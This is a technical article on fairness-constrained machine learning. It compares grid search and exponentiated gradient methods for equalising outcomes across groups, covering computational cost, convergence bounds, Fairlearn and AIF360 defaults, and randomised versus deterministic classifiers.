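Randomisation somewhat reduces the number of classifiers a developer must store. The developer can mix neighbouring classifiers to reach trade-offs that lie between theirs, usually with a small loss of accuracy, so the stored classifiers can be further apart. But keeping that loss small still requires a number of classifiers that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is more practical to decide first which trade-offs are of interest and compute only those.

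### Keeping the grid small

Some libraries avoid this growth by fixing the number of training runs regardless of the number of groups. Fairlearn and AIF360 both default to 10 grid points. The grid then gets coarser as dimensions are added. Ten points amount to about 2.2 values per axis in three dimensions and 1.4 in seven. Equalised odds with four groups has 64 combinations of positive and negative multipliers, too many for a 10-point grid to try each one.

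Fairlearn's documentation for GridSearch does not mention this problem or give advice on how the number of points should change with the number of groups. The final selection rule does not reveal the problem either, because it picks the best of the trained classifiers even if all of them are poor. A developer can test for it by doubling the number of points. If the frontier improves noticeably, the original grid had too few points.

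Another response is to leave out the corners of the grid, where all the multipliers are large. If each multiplier can move up to five steps from zero in either direction, each axis has 11 values. A full grid includes every combination of these values, while a bounded-sum grid keeps only the combinations in which the absolute numbers of steps sum to five or fewer.

| Case | Dimensions | Full grid | Bounded-sum grid |
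|---|---|---|---|
| 4 groups, demographic parity | 3 | 1,331 | 231 |
| 4 groups, equalised odds | 6 | 1.8 million | 3,653 |
| 8 groups, demographic parity | 7 | 19.5 million | 7,183 |
| 8 groups, equalised odds | 14 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 177,045 |

The bounded-sum count comes from choosing which i multipliers are not zero, giving each a sign and sharing out the steps among them:

Σ_i 2^i × C(d, i) × C(5, i), for i from 0 to 5,

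where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of d. With five steps, this grows roughly as the fifth power of d and not exponentially. Eight groups under equalised odds would take two days at one second per run, instead of 12 million years.

The sum can be limited without losing classifiers that many developers would choose. It equals the slope of the frontier when all the constraints share one tolerance, so a limit of 2 excludes only the stretches where tightening the tolerance by one percentage point adds more than two percentage points of error. In the three-group example the sum never exceeds 0.27. Agarwal and colleagues put a similar limit on the sum in exponentiated gradient.

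The sum also depends on how the developer removes the redundant dimension. The easiest way is to set one group's multiplier to zero. In the earlier 80/20 example, a multiplier of 0.4 on the larger group has the same effect as −0.1 on the smaller one. Setting the largest group's multiplier to zero therefore usually keeps the sum small, while setting a small group's multiplier to zero can push good solutions outside the limit.

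A bounded-sum grid has limited resolution. With five steps in total, at most five multipliers can be nonzero, and if five are, each is exactly one step from zero. This matters less when the tolerance is loose, because a group's multiplier is zero unless its violation reaches the tolerance, so only the most extreme groups need nonzero multipliers. As the tolerance tightens, more groups reach it. In seven dimensions, allowing seven steps instead of five raises the number of grid points from 7,183 to 48,639. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the number of grid points again grows exponentially.

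Fairlearn's documentation describes the grid limit as the largest multiplier to generate and does not mention the multipliers' sum. GridSearch stores every set of multipliers it tries in `lambda_vecs_`, so a developer can check how the points are spread and, if necessary, supply a grid with a bounded sum instead.

### Random and Bayesian search

Random search draws each set of multipliers at random and stops when the budget runs out. According to *AutoMLExperimentExtension.cs*, the .NET version of Fairlearn uses a random tuner by default for what the code calls a grid search. If the user sets the grid limit separately, it uses a tuner with "cost-frugal" in its name instead.

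Random search has two advantages over a grid of the same size. First, it tests more values of each multiplier. In three dimensions, a grid of 1,000 points tests only 10 values of each multiplier, while 1,000 random draws test 1,000. If only one of the three multipliers has much effect, random search covers it far more finely. Second, redundant multipliers do little harm. With three groups, six random multipliers still produce points scattered randomly over the two dimensions that matter, although the scatter may be uneven.

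The range still matters. The .NET version draws both of a group's multipliers between −10 and 10 by default. Under demographic parity, only the difference between them affects the classifier, and that difference falls between −2 and 2, the range of the Python version's default grid, in only 19% of draws.

Random search, unlike a grid, can leave large regions unexplored, and the number of draws it needs still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the multipliers for the desired compromise must fall within a particular tenth of the range on every axis. In three dimensions, one draw in 1,000 succeeds, and the developer needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of at least one success. In seven dimensions, the developer needs about 30 million.

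Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next training run. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, fit one statistical model that predicts performance from the settings and another that predicts the violation. Both models also estimate their own uncertainty. The next setting is the one that maximises

(expected improvement on the best fair classifier so far) × (probability that the violation is at most ε).

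Until the search has found a classifier that meets the tolerance, it uses only the probability.

Perrone and colleagues search over hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm, instead of over multipliers. The number of hyperparameters does not depend on the number of groups, so adding groups does not add dimensions to the search. On data about criminal reoffending, changing only the hyperparameters of a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04 while accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67. But hyperparameters cannot be aimed at a particular group. Limiting the size of a decision tree may happen to narrow a gap, whereas a multiplier directly changes the penalty for accepting members of one group. With many groups, there may be no hyperparameter setting that brings all of them within the tolerance.

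The same procedure could search over multipliers, but the developer has to choose the tolerance before the search begins. Perrone and colleagues note that recovering the whole frontier requires a different, multi-objective strategy, which is slower and takes more computation. Each choice also depends on earlier results, so the training runs cannot all take place at once. And the statistical models learn mostly from nearby settings, which are few when the space has many dimensions.

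Perrone and colleagues describe two ways to handle several constraints, and both have drawbacks. The first merges the constraints into a single yes-or-no answer, so a classifier that satisfies them for seven of eight groups looks the same as one that satisfies none. The second models each constraint separately and multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the constraints are independent. Under demographic parity they are not, because the groups' violations must balance. With two groups of equal size, the violations are always equal and opposite, so if each group has a 50% chance of meeting the tolerance, the chance that both do is also 50%, but multiplying gives 25%.

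Random search also doesn't use the constraint violations measured after each training run, even though they show directly which multipliers to raise or lower. A Bayesian model has to infer those directions from repeated trials.

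## Exponentiated gradient: adjusting the multipliers step by step

Exponentiated gradient updates the multipliers after each training run, based on the fairness violations just measured. If the latest classifier selects members of a group too often, the next training run penalizes positive predictions for that group more heavily. Agarwal and colleagues describe the procedure as a two-player game and use game theory to put an upper bound on the number of steps it takes.

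### The game

In this game, the learner chooses a classifier Q, which may be randomised, and a second player chooses the multipliers. The learner tries to minimise the Lagrangian, which is the error plus each constraint's violation beyond the tolerance, weighted by its multiplier. The second player tries to maximise it. If Q violates a constraint by more than the tolerance, the second player can increase the Lagrangian by raising that constraint's multiplier. With no upper limit on the multipliers, the Lagrangian could grow forever, so the learner has to choose a classifier that satisfies every constraint. The most accurate of these classifiers is the solution to the original constrained problem.

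The algorithm needs an upper limit, so Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B. With this cap, the learner may accept a small violation if doing so reduces error enough. They prove that when the players are within ν of an equilibrium, the violation on the training data exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, provided that some classifier satisfies the constraints. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the excess is at most about 0.01. With B = 1, the guarantee allows an excess of more than 1, which makes it useless.

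An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. One always exists here because the payoff is linear in both choices and the learner may randomise. Without randomisation, there may be no equilibrium. In Agarwal and Deshpande's population, for example, the learner's best response changes whenever the multiplier crosses 0.5, and each response gives the player setting the multiplier a reason to move it back across 0.5, so the players never reach an equilibrium.

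### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the training data, the constraints, the cap B, the precision ν and a learning rate η, which sets how much the multipliers change at each step. The algorithm keeps a score θ_k for each inequality.

1. Set every score to 0.
2. Turn the scores into multipliers: λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)).
3. Train a classifier h_t on the weighted data that these multipliers produce.
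4. Average the results so far. The randomised classifier Q̂ draws each of the t trained classifiers with probability 1/t, and λ̂ is the average of the t sets of multipliers.
5. Calculate how much each player could gain by abandoning the average while the other keeps to it.
6. If the larger of the two gains is at most ν, stop and return Q̂.
7. Otherwise add η(γ_k(h_t) − ε) to each score and go back to step 2.

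The method gets its name because adding to a score multiplies its exponential. The extra 1 in the denominator of step 2 represents the option of applying no penalty, and it lets the multipliers shrink towards zero when the classifiers satisfy all the constraints by a clear margin.

The larger gain in step 5 is the duality gap. The best alternative for the player who sets the multipliers is easy to find. It sets the multiplier on the constraint that Q̂ violates most to B and the rest to zero, or sets them all to zero if Q̂ is within the tolerance everywhere. The learner's best alternative is the classifier that minimises the Lagrangian at λ̂, and finding it takes another training run. Each iteration therefore takes two training runs as Agarwal and colleagues write the algorithm. The developer can use the gap to judge how good Q̂ is, because a gap of ν means that its training error is at most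 2ν above the lowest error of any randomised classifier that satisfies the constraints.

The algorithm returns the average because the latest classifier may be far from fair. In Agarwal and Deshpande's population, the multiplier stays near 0.5 and training keeps producing both unfair classifiers. If one appears more often, its violations push the multiplier towards values that produce the other, so the average approaches the equal mixture that grid search misses.

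### One update in numbers

Suppose groups a and b are the same size, and the ordinary classifier selects 60% of group a and 20% of group b. The overall rate is 40%, so the violations are +0.2 and −0.2. The tolerance is 0.01, the cap B is 1 and the learning rate is 2.

Demographic parity with two groups has four inequalities. All the scores start at 0, so each multiplier starts at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The multiplier for selecting group a too often cancels the one for selecting it too rarely, and the same happens for group b. The first training run therefore uses unadjusted costs and returns the ordinary classifier. Its violations then change the scores:

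| Inequality | Violation | New score | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a selected too often | +0.2 | 2 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 0.38 | 0.279 |
| Group a selected too rarely | −0.2 | 2 × (−0.2 − 0.01) = −0.42 | 0.125 |
| Group b selected too often | −0.2 | −0.42 | 0.125 |
| Group b selected too rarely | +0.2 | 0.38 | 0.279 |

The net multiplier is now 0.154 for group a and −0.154 for group b. Each group is half the data, so dividing by its share changes the penalty for a positive prediction by +0.31 in group a and −0.31 in group b. An ordinary mistake has a penalty of 1. A classifier that can tell the groups apart will therefore accept applicants from group a who are more than about 65% likely to repay and applicants from group b who are more than about 35% likely to repay.

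Suppose the second classifier overshoots and selects 35% of group a and 45% of group b. Group a's violation is now −0.05, and the next update cuts the adjustment from 0.31 to 0.23. The average of the two classifiers still favours group a, with a violation of 0.075.

The duality gap also falls. After the first iteration, the learner cannot improve on the ordinary classifier, which is already the best response to multipliers that cancel. The multiplier player could gain 0.198 by moving the whole multiplier budget to one of the two violated inequalities. If the first classifier has an error of 20% and the second has 22%, this possible gain falls to about 0.06 after the second iteration.

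### Why the number of constraints matters so little

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after at most

4ρ²B² log(N + 1) / ν²

iterations, if the learning rate is ν/(2ρ²B). Here N is the number of inequalities, B is the cap on the sum of the multipliers and ν is the duality gap at which the algorithm stops. The symbol ρ is the largest amount, in either direction, by which any classifier's violation can differ from the tolerance. It is at most 2 for demographic parity and equalised odds. The logarithm is the natural one.

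For demographic parity, the table compares the bound with a grid of 10 values per axis.

| Groups | Inequalities | Bound, relative to two groups | Training runs for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.8 | 10 million |
| 32 | 64 | 2.6 | 10^31 |

The logarithm comes from multiplying the prices. Think of exp(θ_k) as the weight of inequality k, and give the option of charging nothing a fixed weight of 1. All the weights start at 1, so their total starts at N + 1. Let g_t be the average of the excesses γ_k(h_t) − ε in iteration t, with each inequality counted according to its share of the total weight. This is what the price-setter actually collects per unit of budget. As long as the steps are small, the total weight grows in that iteration by a factor of at most exp(ηg_t + η²ρ²). After T iterations, its logarithm is therefore at most

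log(N + 1) + η Σ_t g_t + η²ρ²T.

No single inequality can weigh more than the total, and the logarithm of its weight is η times the sum of its excesses. Dividing by η gives, for every inequality,

sum of its excesses ≤ Σ_t g_t + log(N + 1)/η + ηρ²T.

So even if the multipliers had been set knowing in advance which constraint to penalize, the total penalty would have been only slightly larger. The number of constraints affects this result only through the total starting weight, N + 1, which enters the bound as log(N + 1).

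The other half of the proof concerns the learner, who answers every set of multipliers with the best classifier for it. No other classifier could have paid less in any iteration, so the learner cannot have done badly on average either. Multiplying the extra terms by the budget B and dividing by T gives a limit on the duality gap:

B log(N + 1)/(ηT) + ηρ²B.

More iterations shrink the first term, and smaller steps shrink the second. The theorem's learning rate makes the second term ν/2, and the stated number of iterations reduces the first to ν/2 as well. With the best learning rate for a fixed number of iterations, the guaranteed gap is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the gap takes four times as many iterations.

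Updating the multipliers by addition instead of multiplication would also work, but the standard bound for additive steps grows in proportion to N. Going from 2 to 32 groups would then raise the bound 16-fold instead of 2.6-fold.

The comparison between numbers of groups keeps B fixed, which may be unrealistic. The multipliers add up to the slope of the frontier, and tightening the parity tolerance by one point may raise error more with 32 groups than with two. If B had to double as a result, the bound would quadruple, a bigger increase than the 30 extra groups cause.

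### How large the bound is

The bound grows slowly but is large even for two groups. With B = 100, ν = 0.01 and ρ = 2, it is 2.6 billion iterations, which would take about 160 years at two one-second training runs per iteration.

Part of the excess comes from ρ. Setting ρ to 2 allows for a tolerance as large as 1, but with a tolerance of 0.01, no classifier's disparity can differ from the tolerance by more than 1.01, which cuts the bound to about a quarter. If the difference stays within 0.2 for every classifier trained along the way, the same proof gives 26 million iterations, which is still far too many. The proof has to cover any sequence of violations, including one chosen adversarially, whereas raising a multiplier usually moves a real classifier in the intended direction.

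The bound on the number of iterations grows with the sample size n. More data reduces the sampling error, but a developer who wants to benefit from this has to solve the problem more precisely. Agarwal and colleagues match the error in the solution to the sampling error by letting ν shrink and B grow with n. For most families of classifiers, ν is then proportional to 1/√n and B to √n. Since the bound contains B²/ν², it grows with n². Ten times as much data therefore allows a hundred times as many iterations, and each iteration also takes longer.

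Developers use far fewer iterations. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) ran the method for 25 iterations on simulated data and 50 on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending. The unconstrained baseline needed even fewer, so the experimenters had to disable early stopping in the code to make it run as long as the fair classifier.

### What the libraries do

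Fairlearn limits the method to 50 iterations by default. A copy of its source file, *exponentiated_gradient.py*, sets the cap B to 1/ε, which is 100 at the default tolerance of 0.01. The initial learning rate is 2/B, or 0.02, which is 1,600 times the rate in the theorem when ν is 0.01 and ρ is 2. Dividing by B keeps the first step about the same size whatever the cap. In the example with selection rates of 60% and 20%, the defaults give a first cost adjustment of 0.32, almost the same as with B = 1 and a learning rate of 2. If the gap shrinks too slowly, the code reduces the learning rate.

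Unless the user supplies a value for ν, the code makes it proportional to the standard error of the first classifier's measured error rate, because there is little point in minimising the error more precisely than we can measure it from the data. For the census example, with about 29,000 training records and an error rate of roughly 15%, one standard error is about 0.002.

The most important addition is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. After each iteration from the second onwards, it looks for the best mixture of the classifiers found so far instead of giving every training run equal weight. It chooses probabilities Q(h) to minimise

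Σ_h Q(h) err(h) + B · s,

where s is the amount by which the mixture's worst violation exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it does not. A few dozen classifiers give a few dozen unknowns, so solving the program takes very little time compared with training on a large data set.

In the worked example, the first classifier has an error of 20% and a violation of +0.2 for group a, and the second has an error of 22% and a violation of −0.05. Weighting them equally gives a violation of 0.075. The linear program gives the first classifier a probability of 24% and the second 76%, which lowers the violation to the tolerance of 0.01, with an error of 21.5%. Plain averaging would need at least three more iterations to reach the tolerance, even if they all returned the second classifier.

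The linear program can only mix existing classifiers, so the multiplier updates are still needed to produce good ones. In each iteration, Fairlearn calculates the gap for both the plain average and the linear program's mixture and keeps whichever has the smaller gap. At the end, it returns the mixture with the smallest gap from any iteration, not necessarily the last.

A developer whose run reaches the 50-iteration limit still has a guarantee, though it may be weak. According to AIF360's *ExponentiatedGradientReduction*, which has the same defaults, the error is within 2 × best_gap of the lowest possible under the tolerance ε, and the violation is at most 2 × (ε + best_gap), where best_gap is the smallest duality gap found. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a gap of 0.03, the violation could be as high as 0.08. Even a gap of zero guarantees only 0.02, because the cap on the multipliers allows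 some excess. These limits apply to the training data and assume that the learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. In Fairlearn, a developer can check the gap in `best_gap_` and the number of training runs in `n_oracle_calls_`.

The older code used the `eps` setting both as the tolerance and to set the cap. According to Fairlearn's *ExponentiatedGradient* page, `eps` has only set the cap since version 0.5.0, although the same page still describes it as the allowed violation. A developer who raises `eps` from 0.01 to 0.1 in a current version therefore lowers the cap from 100 to 10 but does not change the tolerance, which is set on the constraint object.

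For each prediction, Fairlearn draws one classifier from the mixture. A fixed random seed makes the results reproducible.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and the tolerance, and that repeated training takes a lot of computation for large data sets and complex models. The 50-iteration limit caps the computation but does not make the method converge sooner.

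### Several classes and several definitions at once

The original algorithm handles two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to any number of classes and lets it enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to receive each class at the same rate, so no one has to choose a favourable class. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true class.

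With two groups and c classes, demographic parity has 4c inequalities, equalised odds has 4c², and the two combined have 4c + 4c². These counts are 12, 36 and 48 for three classes, and 20, 100 and 120 for five. Going from 12 inequalities to 120 increases the iteration bound by a factor of only 1.9.

The training step is harder to generalise. With two classes, one label and one weight per case fully describe the costs, but with three or more, each wrong answer may have its own cost. The generalised method computes a weight for every class, uses the class with the highest positive weight as the label, and passes on a single weight for the case. The learning algorithm then treats all other classes as equally wrong, so it may fall short of the best response. The convergence theorem includes a term τ for the size of this shortfall, which further iterations do not reduce.

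Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the method on seven multi-class data sets and three binary ones, each with two groups. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times. The tolerance was 0.05, the learning rate was 2 and the main learning algorithm was logistic regression. The table shows average test results for the ordinary classifier, the demographic parity version and the combined version. The gap is the largest difference between the two groups' rates of receiving any one class.

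| Data set | Gap, ordinary | Gap, parity | Gap, combined | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, parity | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Crime in US communities | 0.382 | 0.193 | 0.233 | 47.4% | 34.3% | 42.6% |
| Drug use | 0.213 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 68.7% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Law school | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.046 | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
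| Obesity | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 66.8% | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.214 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 47.3% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| Wine quality | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 45.4% | 45.9% | 45.7% |

On most of the data sets, the gap fell by about half or more and accuracy barely changed. Some of these successes were easy. The ordinary wine classifier is right 45.4% of the time, and always guessing the most common class would be right 45.3%, so there was almost no accuracy to lose. The gap on the obesity data was already as small as the tolerance.

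The method did poorly on the crime data, which has one of the largest numbers of classes. The parity version lost 13 percentage points of accuracy and still left a gap of 0.193, although a tolerance of 0.05 allows two groups to differ by no more than 0.10. It did much better with XGBoost, a stronger learning algorithm that combines many small decision trees, which reduced the gap from 0.410 to 0.055. The F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.462 to 0.406 with XGBoost, compared with a fall from 0.427 to 0.281 with logistic regression. The poor results on the crime data therefore seem to come at least partly from the learner's responses and not from the multiplier updates.

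Other XGBoost results are harder to interpret because the law school and contraceptive data sets probably include some feature that reveals the correct label. Without constraints, XGBoost correctly classified every law school case and 99.6% of the contraceptive cases, compared with 67% and 61% for logistic regression.

The study's results on the two-class census data show why a developer might want both definitions. Enforcing demographic parity alone cut the gap in selection rates from 0.185 to 0.018, but it raised the gap in equal opportunity, which compares people with the same true label, from 0.140 to 0.269. Enforcing equalised odds alone brought the selection-rate gap to 0.095 and the equal-opportunity gap to 0.042. Enforcing both brought them to 0.077 and 0.119, with an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary classifier. The combined version's improvement in equal opportunity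 is small compared with the standard deviation between folds, 0.094.

The two definitions conflict whenever the groups have different shares of positive labels. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other have positive labels, and a classifier accepts 60% of the positives and 5% of the negatives in both. It satisfies equalised odds exactly but selects 21.5% of the first group and 10.5% of the second. The difference in selection rates disappears only if the classifier accepts positives and negatives at the same rate, which makes it useless. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become vacuous for contradictory definitions. Combining the two is useful only if the tolerance is loose enough to allow an informative classifier.

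Boubekraoui and colleagues also compared their method with two others on problems with several classes. It clearly outperformed Blackbox, which adjusts the predictions of a finished classifier. The results against DEMV, which resamples the training data, were closer. With logistic regression, DEMV had a better overall trade-off than the parity and combined versions of their method, but not better than the equalised odds version. With random forests, DEMV did best. Results were stable on most data sets when they varied the tolerance up to 0.1 and the learning rate from 1 to 10. They varied most on the obesity and crime data, which have the most classes, so the Turing Institute's warning about sensitivity may matter more for problems with many classes.

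On a laptop, training took about 10 seconds on average for the parity and equalised odds versions, about 6 seconds for the combined version, and 2 seconds for ordinary logistic regression. The combined version was the fastest of the three constrained versions, although it had the most constraints. This is consistent with training time depending little on the number of constraints, but the study does not report how many iterations each version took. None of its data sets has more than two groups, so its extra constraints come only from more classes and more fairness definitions.

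## Grid search and exponentiated gradient compared

Grid search trains its classifiers once, and a developer can then choose among them for any tolerance. Exponentiated gradient works towards one tolerance at a time, so tracing the frontier requires a separate run for each point. Grid search takes less compute when there are few groups, but each extra dimension of the grid multiplies that compute by the number of values per axis, while the compute for repeated exponentiated gradient runs barely changes.

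### The cost of a whole frontier

A full grid with r values on each of d axes takes r^d training runs. Exponentiated gradient takes

(number of tolerances) × (iterations per tolerance) × (training runs per iteration).

Ten tolerances give a usable curve, and Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient runs for at most 50 iterations by default. Each iteration takes one training run, or two if the algorithm trains a second classifier to measure the duality gap, so ten tolerances take 500 to 1,000 training runs if each reaches the limit. With r = 10, a grid takes 100 runs in two dimensions, 1,000 in three and 10,000 in four, so the two methods need about the same number in three dimensions. Demographic parity needs K − 1 dimensions for K groups, so it reaches three dimensions with four groups. Equalised odds needs twice as many dimensions, so the grid takes fewer runs than exponentiated gradient with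 two groups but 10 to 20 times as many with three.

By this count, the demographic parity grid that Agarwal and colleagues ruled out for their four-group census data would have taken about as much computation as ten runs of exponentiated gradient. The equalised odds grid would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 times as much.

Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even dimension:

d = log(training runs for exponentiated gradient) / log r.

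The table shows how it moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Runs for exponentiated gradient | Break-even dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tolerances, r = 10 | 500 to 1,000 | 2.7 to 3.0 |
| r = 31, as in Fairlearn's census example | 500 to 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| r = 5 | 500 to 1,000 | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Convergence after 10 iterations | 100 to 200 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| One tolerance only | 50 to 100 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
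| 100 tolerances | 5,000 to 10,000 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

The break-even point depends on the logarithm of the budget for exponentiated gradient, so even large changes in the budget have little effect on it. Ten times as many tolerances raise it by one dimension, or one more group under demographic parity. The bounded-sum grid, which leaves out the corners, does somewhat better than a full grid. With up to five steps in total, it takes 231 runs in three dimensions, 681 in four and 1,683 in five, so it breaks even between three and five dimensions.

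With the same amount of computation, the two methods can produce solutions of different quality. A grid with ten values per axis may be too coarse, and 50 iterations of exponentiated gradient may leave a large duality gap, especially with many groups. Exponentiated gradient at least provides a measure of how far its solution may be from optimal, which grid search does not.

The grid compares better with exponentiated gradient on elapsed time than on total computation, because its training runs are independent and can all run at once. Each iteration of exponentiated gradient depends on the violations from the previous one. A developer can run the ten tolerances in parallel on ten machines, but more machines help only if they speed up individual training runs. If each run takes an hour, exponentiated gradient takes 50 to 100 hours on ten or more machines. A three-dimensional grid takes 100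 hours on ten machines and one hour on 1,000. A five-dimensional grid, enough for six groups under demographic parity, takes 100 hours on 1,000 machines, although it uses 100 to 200 times as much computation as exponentiated gradient.

### Classifiers that no multiplier selects

The two methods also differ in which compromises they can reach. Suppose the learning algorithm can produce only three classifiers:

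- A has an error of 0.15 and a violation of 0.20.
- B has an error of 0.18 and a violation of 0.12.
- C has an error of 0.20 and no violation.

None of the three classifiers dominates another, so all three are on the frontier of single classifiers. For each multiplier λ, grid search picks the classifier with the lowest error plus λ times violation. The table gives that sum for three values of λ.

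| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| 0.40 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

B beats A only when λ is above 0.375, and it beats C only when λ is below about 0.167. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so B never wins, however fine the grid. B comes closest at λ = 0.25, where it still loses by 0.01.

On a plot of error against violation, B lies above the straight line from A to C. The points on that line are mixtures of A and C. A randomised classifier that uses A for 60% of predictions and C for 40% has a violation of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, the same as B's, and an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, which is lower than B's. B is therefore not needed if random decisions are acceptable.

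If they are not, B matters. The next table compares the lowest error available at several tolerances.

| Tolerance | Mixture of A and C | Best single classifier | Best that grid search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15% | 15% (A) | 15% (A) |
| 0.15 | 16.25% | 18% (B) | 20% (C) |
| 0.12 | 17% | 18% (B) | 20% (C) |
| 0.05 | 18.75% | 20% (C) | 20% (C) |

At a tolerance of 0.15, banning randomisation raises error by 1.75 percentage points, and grid search's inability to find B adds another two. Exponentiated gradient does not help, because at the solution it mixes only classifiers that minimise the Lagrangian. A developer who searches the mixture for a good deterministic classifier will find A and C again.

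This limitation comes from adding the objectives together, and it affects other fairness problems too. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that weighted sums can miss frontier solutions when the set of available decision rules is not convex. They instead minimise the largest weighted shortfall (a Chebyshev scalarisation), which can reach points like B.

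A developer can calculate the most that a missed classifier could reduce error. Suppose A and C are neighbours on the grid's frontier. No classifier can have both a lower error and a lower violation than A, because the grid search would have selected it instead of A at the same multiplier. Any missed classifier whose violation is between those of A and C therefore has at least A's error, so using C instead raises the error by at most the difference in error between A and C, which is five percentage points here. If neighbouring classifiers on a real frontier differ by only 0.2 points of error, searching for a missed one is hardly worthwhile.

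Real learners do not always find the lowest weighted error, so they may also produce a classifier like B by accident. This is a reason to keep all the trained classifiers.

A developer can also mix classifiers after a grid search. The linear program that Fairlearn uses in exponentiated gradient needs only each classifier's error and violations, so applying it to the grid's classifiers would produce the mixtures of A and C without further training. With two groups, a fine grid followed by the linear program should come close to what exponentiated gradient finds, but with many groups the grid will probably lack some of the classifiers that a good mixture needs.

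Grid search without mixing cannot guarantee that a tolerance will be met. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, states that AIF360's grid search guarantees a gap between two groups of at most twice the allowed violation. This guarantee fails in Agarwal and Deshpande's population, where no multiplier yields a violation smaller than 1/4. The sheet also describes the method as exponentiated gradient and says that it returns a randomised classifier, so the stated guarantee may be the one for exponentiated gradient.

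### Random decisions about people

A lottery between A and C affects only the people on whom the two classifiers disagree. Their chance of acceptance is either 60% or 40%, depending on which classifier accepts them, while everyone else gets the same decision whichever classifier is drawn. If both classifiers rank people in roughly the same way and differ mainly in their cut-offs, the people they disagree on are the borderline cases.

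*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects objections to a cruder kind of randomisation, which takes an unfair classifier and randomises some answers in the better-served group until the groups' error rates match. One objection is that chance determines who receives a random answer, rather than how uncertain the classifier was about them. This objection is weaker against a mixture of classifiers if the random draw affects only borderline cases, but flexible models such as decision trees can also give different answers for people who are not borderline under either model.

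Another objection to this kind of randomisation is that nobody gains. The worse-served group gets the same predictions as before, and the better-served group gets worse ones. The problem is achieving parity by making more mistakes in one group, which a deterministic classifier can also do, so removing the randomisation would not fix it.

Randomness can also make a classifier harder to manipulate. An applicant just below a deterministic cut-off can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance by exaggerating slightly. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* argues that a randomised classifier offers significant protection against this if it gives similar people similar chances. A mixture of two classifiers offers only part of this protection, because the chance of acceptance rises in one or two jumps rather than gradually.

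If an organisation must give the same person the same answer every time, it can try to turn the mixture into a deterministic rule. The obvious ways lose the fairness:

- Drawing one classifier at the start and using it for everybody gives a violation of either 0.20 or 0, and the 0.12 holds only on average over draws that never take place.
- Accepting everyone whose chance of acceptance is at least half reproduces A, because A has a probability of 60%. The violation is back to 0.20.

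A better method is to use a hash function, which turns each record into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same record. If the number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below 0.6, the system uses A, and otherwise it uses C. Across many applicants, about 60% get A's answer, so the overall error and violation stay close to those of the mixture. If a group has 1,000 applicants and the classifiers disagree about 200 of them, the number accepted among those 200 has a standard deviation of about seven people, or 0.7 percentage points of the group's selection rate.

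Hashing an applicant's record may give similar people different answers, since two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can have unrelated hashes. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* reports this problem for an earlier construction and looks for deterministic classifiers that preserve both the overall rates and the similar treatment of similar people. An applicant who can edit the record can also get a new draw, which brings back the problem of repeated attempts. Hashing a fixed identifier, such as a customer number, prevents repeated attempts this way.

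Hashing the features also fails when many people share them. In Agarwal and Deshpande's population, every member of the advantaged group has the same features, so all of them would have the same hash. The rule would accept all of them or none, and the size of the violation would again be 1/4. Using an identifier solves this problem too, but only by permanently treating applicants with identical features differently.

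Mixtures have another drawback when an organisation needs a ranking as well as a yes-or-no decision. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses income data from Alabama to compare models pre-trained for tabular data with conventional models trained by exponentiated gradient. With age as the protected attribute, exponentiated gradient had the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on two of the three fairness measures. Its results dropped sharply when accuracy was replaced by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The paper attributes this to randomised ensembles, which give up calibrated scores to satisfy the constraints.

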